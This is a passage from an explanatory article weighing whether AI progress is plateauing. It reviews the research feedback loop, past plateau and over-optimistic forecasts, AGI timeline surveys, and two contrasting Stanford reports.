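That figure falls short of the 15% threshold, and is itself probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and research depends on computing power as well as labour. In a METR survey, technical workers reported that AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. The table shows what each figure would imply. A strength of 1 means the loop sustains itself. The last column shows how fast research effort from people and chips would have to grow to keep methods improving threefold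 a year if training compute stayed the same.

| Productivity gain over 16 points | Extra effort per point | Strength of the loop | Growth in other research effort needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 3-fold a year |
| 1.4-fold | 2.1% | 0.14 | 2.6-fold |
| 2-fold | 4.4% | 0.28 | 2.2-fold |
| 4-fold | 9% | 0.56 | 1.6-fold |
| 11.7-fold | 17% | 1 | none |

(The last row shows 17% because growth compounds. The 15% threshold is the same rate expressed as a logarithm.)

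By this estimate, AI already offsets some of the rising cost of progress, but companies still have to increase their own effort every year. If Anthropic's staff are right about their productivity, that increase could be roughly half as large on a logarithmic scale as it would be without AI.

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is more sceptical. He calculates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. That puts its current strength at 0.1 to 0.2, close to the figure for a 1.4-fold gain in productivity. Naam still expects AI to improve faster than almost any other technology, and he admits that he could be wrong.

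The 9% figure is an average over more than a year, so it could hide a recent increase. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. In a note for METR (2026), two of the researchers behind the 15% threshold call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### The case for an explosion

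Chan and colleagues take that possibility more seriously than Naam does. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, along with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They agree that the loop has not yet reached the threshold, but think newer systems are probably getting close.

Much of their case rests on how many AI researchers a company could run. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and in one set of research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on attempts of up to eight hours:

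10¹³ tokens a day ÷ 500,000 tokens per researcher-day = 20 million researchers

Allowing for a tenfold error either way, the estimate is 2 million to 200 million AI researchers, whereas the leading companies employ thousands of human researchers. The calculation assumes that an AI as good as a human expert would cost no more to run than today's models. So many AI researchers might also duplicate much of each other's work or run out of chips for experiments. The equations behind the forecast may not apply to a sudden thousandfold increase in researchers, because economists have tested them mainly on industries that grow by a few per cent a year.

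Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, "is starting to happen across the industry". He may well be right, because AI can contribute to its own improvement long before the process can sustain itself. He wants companies and governments to slow development. If they did, progress might level off for reasons unrelated to diminishing returns.

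### Faster progress at what?

Even a self-sustaining loop might not lead to general intelligence. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help AI improve algorithms from the broad abilities that most other work requires. Improvements to algorithms are easier to check than most other work, so AI could keep getting better at speeding up its own training while improving only gradually at everything else.

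Progress could also stall within AI research itself. By Amdahl's law, if training has two stages that use equal resources and AI can improve only one of them, training can become at most twice as efficient. Similarly, if a program already uses a chip at half its maximum speed, improving the program can at most double that speed. Progress would then speed up only until AI ran out of things it could improve.

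However, one narrow discovery could have broad effects. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI trying to raise its test scores might discover a way for models to learn from very few examples and update their parameters during use. That would give chatbots the continual learning they now lack, even if the AI that discovered it was still a poor substitute for most employees.

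## How have forecasts of a plateau fared, and what do forecasters expect now?

People have claimed that AI progress was stalling since at least 2018, and AI has kept improving after each claim. Some of them were right that one method was yielding smaller gains, but wrong to expect progress as a whole to stop. The boldest forecasts of rapid progress have also been wrong, because they predicted advances too early. Most forecasters now expect AGI to arrive eventually. Their dates typically fall between 2028 and 2050 and depend heavily on how AGI is defined.

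### "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall"

The best-known prediction of a plateau is Gary Marcus's essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in Nautilus in March 2022, almost nine months before ChatGPT came out. (Deep learning is the use of neural networks with many layers, which include all LLMs.) The text is more cautious than the title. Marcus wrote that the field "may already be running into scaling limits" and was perhaps close to diminishing returns. He cited research on models larger than GPT-3, in which extra size had begun to help less with truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. A Google paper had found that larger models became more fluent but no more trustworthy.

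His specific claims have had mixed results:

| Marcus's claim in 2022 | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Scaling falters on reasoning and common sense | Both improved greatly, though much of the gain in reasoning came from new kinds of training |
| GPT-3 cannot combine information from basic web searches | Chatbots do this routinely, with a search engine attached |
| Larger models are no more trustworthy | Models improved, but they still invent facts |
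| Scaling laws are observations that may not last | The laws have held up fairly well, but companies no longer rely on pre-training alone |
| AI needs symbols and rules as well as neural networks | Unresolved, since the best models now write and run their own programs |

One of Marcus's own examples was a story he gave GPT-3 about someone who accidentally pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks the mixture and dies. Such mistakes soon became much rarer. A reader of Marcus's newsletter pointed out that GPT-4, a significant advance, appeared only a year after the essay.

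The first row of the table makes Marcus look more mistaken than he was. The large improvement in reasoning came after developers began to train models for it, so he had some grounds for doubting that size alone would bring it.

Marcus also pointed to a 2021 contest in NetHack, a computer game that creates a new dungeon each time, so players can't memorise the map. The best program built from hand-written rules and symbols beat the best neural network by three to one. He concluded that neural networks do poorly in unfamiliar situations. GPT-6 Astra has since mastered unfamiliar games, partly by inventing symbols and writing programs, so both sides can cite the result as support.

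In a later interview, Marcus said the essay explained why scaling wouldn't lead to AGI. Nothing has refuted that claim, because AGI hasn't arrived and companies have stopped relying on scale alone. But the essay also suggested that the limits were close, which was wrong for the systems that companies went on to build. Marcus stood by his concerns in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, and argued that progress in some directions doesn't mean progress in all of them.

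Marcus had already written in *Deep Learning*, a 2018 paper, that the technique "may well be approaching a wall", and added that he had anticipated this in 2012. Because the warning has been around for so long and has no date attached, readers can learn very little from it about when progress will slow.

### The disappointing models of November 2024

In November 2024, two news outlets citing unnamed sources reported that new models were disappointing the AI companies building them. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. A few days later, Bloomberg reported that Orion had done badly on coding questions unlike those in its training, that a new version of Google's Gemini had fallen short of the company's hopes, and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus had beaten its predecessor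 by less than its size and cost seemed to justify. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on social media that "there is no wall".

The reports proved largely accurate. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5, which disappointed many people, and Anthropic never released Claude 3.5 Opus. The reports were good evidence that gains from larger pre-training runs had become expensive.

The reports were poor evidence of a general slowdown. OpenAI had already released an early version of o1, and announced the results of o3 that December. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index then rose faster than before.

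### GPT-5 and "as good as it's going to be"

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after more than two years of anticipation. Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, found the model slightly better than earlier ones for some purposes and worse for others. His *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* summarised an article he wrote for The New Yorker that month. Within days of the release, more than 4,000 users signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o, which they preferred. Marcus called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming".

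Newport compared pre-training to building a car and later training to tuning it. He argued that after the large improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4, bigger models brought smaller gains, so companies turned to tuning the models they already had. He expected products to improve gradually, without further large leaps, and asked whether AI was about as good as it would be "for a while".

GPT-5's launch made the model look worse than it was. The software that decided whether a question needed the reasoning version failed for part of the first day, so many users got weaker answers than OpenAI had intended. People also compared GPT-5 with models that were only a few months old. It scored about 8 points higher than o1 on the Capabilities Index but 24 points higher than GPT-4. OpenAI had already released much of the improvement since GPT-4 in smaller updates, so no single one seemed large.

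Newport's forecast fared badly over the next year. The 50% time horizon rose from about three and a half hours for GPT-5 to a reported working week for GPT-6 Astra, and the Capabilities Index rose about 1.6 times as fast as it had between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

Marcus told Newport that he didn't hear many companies saying the 2025 models were much more useful than those of 2024. Companies' experience is worth checking because they care more about useful work than test scores. Spending on coding agents rose steeply at the firm studied by He and colleagues, which suggests that at least one company found the newer models worth paying for.

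Newport described the change in methods accurately. He was also right that the gains from later training would be more focused, since the fastest progress has come in fields such as mathematics and software. But he wrongly assumed that focused gains would be small.

The next plateau forecast could still be right despite these failures. As long as progress continues, every plateau forecast that has come due will have been wrong, and the first correct one may look just like the others beforehand. The reasons the forecasts failed are more informative. In 2022 and 2024, people mistook the limits of one method of improving models for the limits of the whole field. In 2025, Newport knew about the newer method but underestimated it. A better plateau forecast would have to explain why the methods companies are moving to will also reach their limits.

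### Forecasts that ran too fast

Optimists have also made wrong forecasts. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should "stop training radiologists now", because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Six years later, AI had not replaced a single radiologist, according to Marcus's essay in Nautilus. The evidence on AI in medicine was still thin in 2026. Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, cites a review of more than 500 studies of clinical AI. Only 5% of them used real clinical data, while nearly half relied on exam-style questions.

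In April 2024 Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than the smartest human probably the next year, or within two years. By any ordinary reading he was wrong, since in March 2026, near the end of that period, the best model scored 0.5% on the ARC-AGI-3 games, which members of the public could learn.

Other claims are harder to grade. Mark Zuckerberg said shortly before GPT-5's release that superintelligence was "now in sight", which could be true for decades. Dario Amodei said more specifically that AI might eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment as high as 20%. That period runs until 2030, so the forecast hasn't failed yet. So far there are only hints of such an effect. Stanford HAI reports that employment among American software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% since 2024, while the number of older developers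 has kept growing, but other things also affect hiring.

The most detailed forecast of fast progress is *AI 2027*, a scenario that five researchers led by Daniel Kokotajlo published in April 2025. In it, AI agents speed up AI research until AI surpasses people by the end of 2027. In February 2026 the team found that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% to 75% of the predicted pace. According to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), the team then moved its expected date for AGI to between 2029 and 2032.

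The scenario put AGI at the end of 2027, 33 months after publication. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the same progress would take 44 months (33 ÷ 0.75), and at 65% it would take 51, so the slower pace alone would delay AGI to between late 2028 and mid-2029. The new range starts at about that point and extends further, perhaps because several members of the team had always expected AGI somewhat later than the scenario did.

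Progress at two-thirds of the forecast's extremely rapid pace is still rapid, so the forecast's error gives little support to people who expect a plateau. The grade also covers only 2025, before the large gains of 2026, and could change if the team repeated the exercise.

Observer credits the scenario with anticipating how quickly coding and research agents would improve, but notes that consumers have been slower to use agents. A feature that let people buy from Walmart inside ChatGPT, for example, had poor results. Walmart had more success with a chatbot in its own app, which about half of the app's users have tried.

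This difference between what AI can do and what people do with it appears in much of the record. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania argues that forecasters of rapid improvement have clearly been right, but that the growth and job losses expected by those who thought AI would transform the world have not yet appeared. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan takes a similar view in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk from a leading machine-learning conference published by AI as Normal Technology in 2026. He accepts that AI is advancing very quickly in software and AI research, but doubts that any single laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. A slow effect on the economy can therefore look like a plateau even when the models are improving.

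### When do forecasters expect AGI?

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive come from several kinds of people. AI Impacts, a research group, surveys researchers who have published at major AI conferences. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveys a standing panel of AI experts, along with "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter a forecast, combines the entries into one date.

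| Source | Who answered | What counts as AGI | Middle forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047, which the group has since moved to 2042 |
| FRI, April to May 2026 | Panel of AI experts | AI outperforms a top-10% professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if AGI arrives before 2100 |
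| FRI, April to May 2026 | Superforecasters | The same | 2047, on the same condition |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | About 1,800 forecasters | One system passes a text conversation test, two written tests and a video-game test ("weakly general AI") | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | About 1,900 forecasters | One system passes a long conversation test, exams and coding problems, and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
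| *AI 2027* team, February 2026 | The scenario's creators | AI surpasses human thinking across a wide range of tasks | 2029 to 2032 |

The two Metaculus forecasts are four years apart, although the site attracts similar people to both questions. The later forecast uses a definition that requires a robot, and robots still have trouble outside controlled settings. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026) reports that they succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, such as folding clothes or washing dishes. Changing the definition can therefore move a forecast by years, even if nobody changes their mind about how fast AI will improve.

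FRI's date needs particular care because it depends on AGI arriving this century. The typical expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If it does arrive by then, there is an even chance that it will do so by 2050. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is then roughly

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

That is 40%, not 50%, though the figure is rough because the typical answers to two questions need not come from the same person. The first answer also implies a 20% chance that the panel won't agree before 2100 that AGI exists. That 20% includes a permanent plateau, but also a ban on advanced AI, a catastrophe that halts research, or experts who can't agree on whether a system qualifies. The typical expert on the panel therefore seems to think a plateau lasting all century is possible but fairly unlikely. A plateau of 10 or 20 years would fit easily within these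 forecasts.

The experts may also be too cautious. FRI compared their earlier predictions with recent benchmark results and concluded that the typical expert substantially underestimates progress. This is a good reason to expect AGI somewhat earlier than the panel does. It would be a stronger reason if benchmarks resembled the jobs in the panel's definition of AGI, which covers every desk-based occupation, including work that no program can grade. Experts could greatly underestimate progress on mathematics tests and still be roughly right about when AI will be able to do the work of lawyers and managers.

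The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio with contributions from more than 100 experts, describes three plausible outcomes by 2030. Progress could slow or level off because of shortages of inputs such as data or energy, continue at its present pace, or speed up dramatically if AI takes over more of AI research. Bengio himself thinks a stall is possible but unlikely.

### Why "scaling won't reach AGI" is a different claim

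Sceptics often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, as evidence that experts expect a plateau. The society published the results in March 2025, when reasoning models were still new. Of 475 respondents, mostly academics, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI.

That is strong agreement, but the question was about a method. A researcher could agree with the 76% and still expect AGI by 2035 if they thought someone would find a way for models to keep learning after release. Similarly, an engineer who said in 1950 that vacuum tubes alone would never put a computer in everyone's pocket would have been right, but computers kept improving for decades because engineers replaced the tubes with transistors.

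Someone could also expect scaling to keep improving chatbots for another ten years and still fall short of AGI. The survey answer amounts to a forecast of a plateau only if we also assume that the gains from scaling will end soon and that no other method will replace them in time, and the survey result supports neither assumption.

It is also unclear whether the AAAI respondents counted additions such as reasoning and tools as "current approaches". If they meant only larger pre-trained models, many people at the companies would agree with them. If they meant everything the companies were doing, the result would be much worse news for the optimists, though the respondents answered before most of the progress of the past 20 months.

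### Two Stanford reports with opposite headlines

In April 2026 Stanford HAI wrote at the top of its annual AI Index that "AI capability is not plateauing." The institute based this on a broad set of tests. On the software test SWE-bench Verified, the best score rose in a year from 60% to nearly 100% of the human level. Lynch adds that agents' success rate rose from 20% to 77.3% on Terminal-Bench, a test of practical computer tasks, and from 15% to 93% on cybersecurity problems.

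That November another Stanford project appeared to contradict it. AI100 asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years, and Michael Wooldridge of Oxford University chaired the 12-member panel for 2026. The panel concludes that scaling "is running into data and compute constraints", according to the summary by Smith (2026) in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, writes under a headline describing scaling as "running out of road" that new high-quality data is running short and the compute for the strongest models is too expensive.

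The AI Index began as part of AI100, and the computer scientist Toby Walsh served on both the Index's steering committee and the AI100 panel. But the Index tracked what AI systems could do, while AI100 described the resources that one method depends on. Systems can keep improving while a method faces growing constraints, as long as developers find other ways to improve them or can still afford the rising cost.

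The AI100 panel expects developers to do so, with the next phase relying on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. It calls the pace of the past five years unprecedented and says that if that pace continues, the next five should be just as surprising. The panel warns about one source of progress but doesn't forecast a plateau.

The Index's co-chairs also warn that benchmarks are saturating and that independent tests don't always confirm what developers report. Fast average progress can hide abilities that have hardly improved. The Index reports a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but also that the best model reads an ordinary clock face correctly only 50.1% of the time.

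The reports could still conflict. Longer reasoning reduces the need for new text but requires more chips, so a shortage of computing power would slow both the new methods and the old one. Most of the Index's evidence comes from 2025 and early 2026, when companies could still buy much more compute every year. That evidence shows that the constraints had not stopped progress by then, but it can't show how well progress would continue if spending levelled off.

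They also seem to disagree about AI's economic benefits. The AI100 panel says that AI "is not yet paying its way", because its benefits don't show up in national economic data or in companies' returns. Stanford HAI estimates that generative AI is worth $172 billion a year to American consumers. Both could be right, since many people use chatbots for free. The difference matters because companies can't fund more computing power with value that users don't pay for.

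AI100 has misjudged scaling before. Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), an announcement of a talk by Wooldridge, says that he would revisit the 2021 panel's predictions and ask why the field's own insiders underestimated how far scaling would go. In 2021 those insiders could see many of the limits that Marcus described a year later. The new panel has better evidence that data and money are getting tight, but experts have found it much easier to identify such limits than to predict when they will slow progress.
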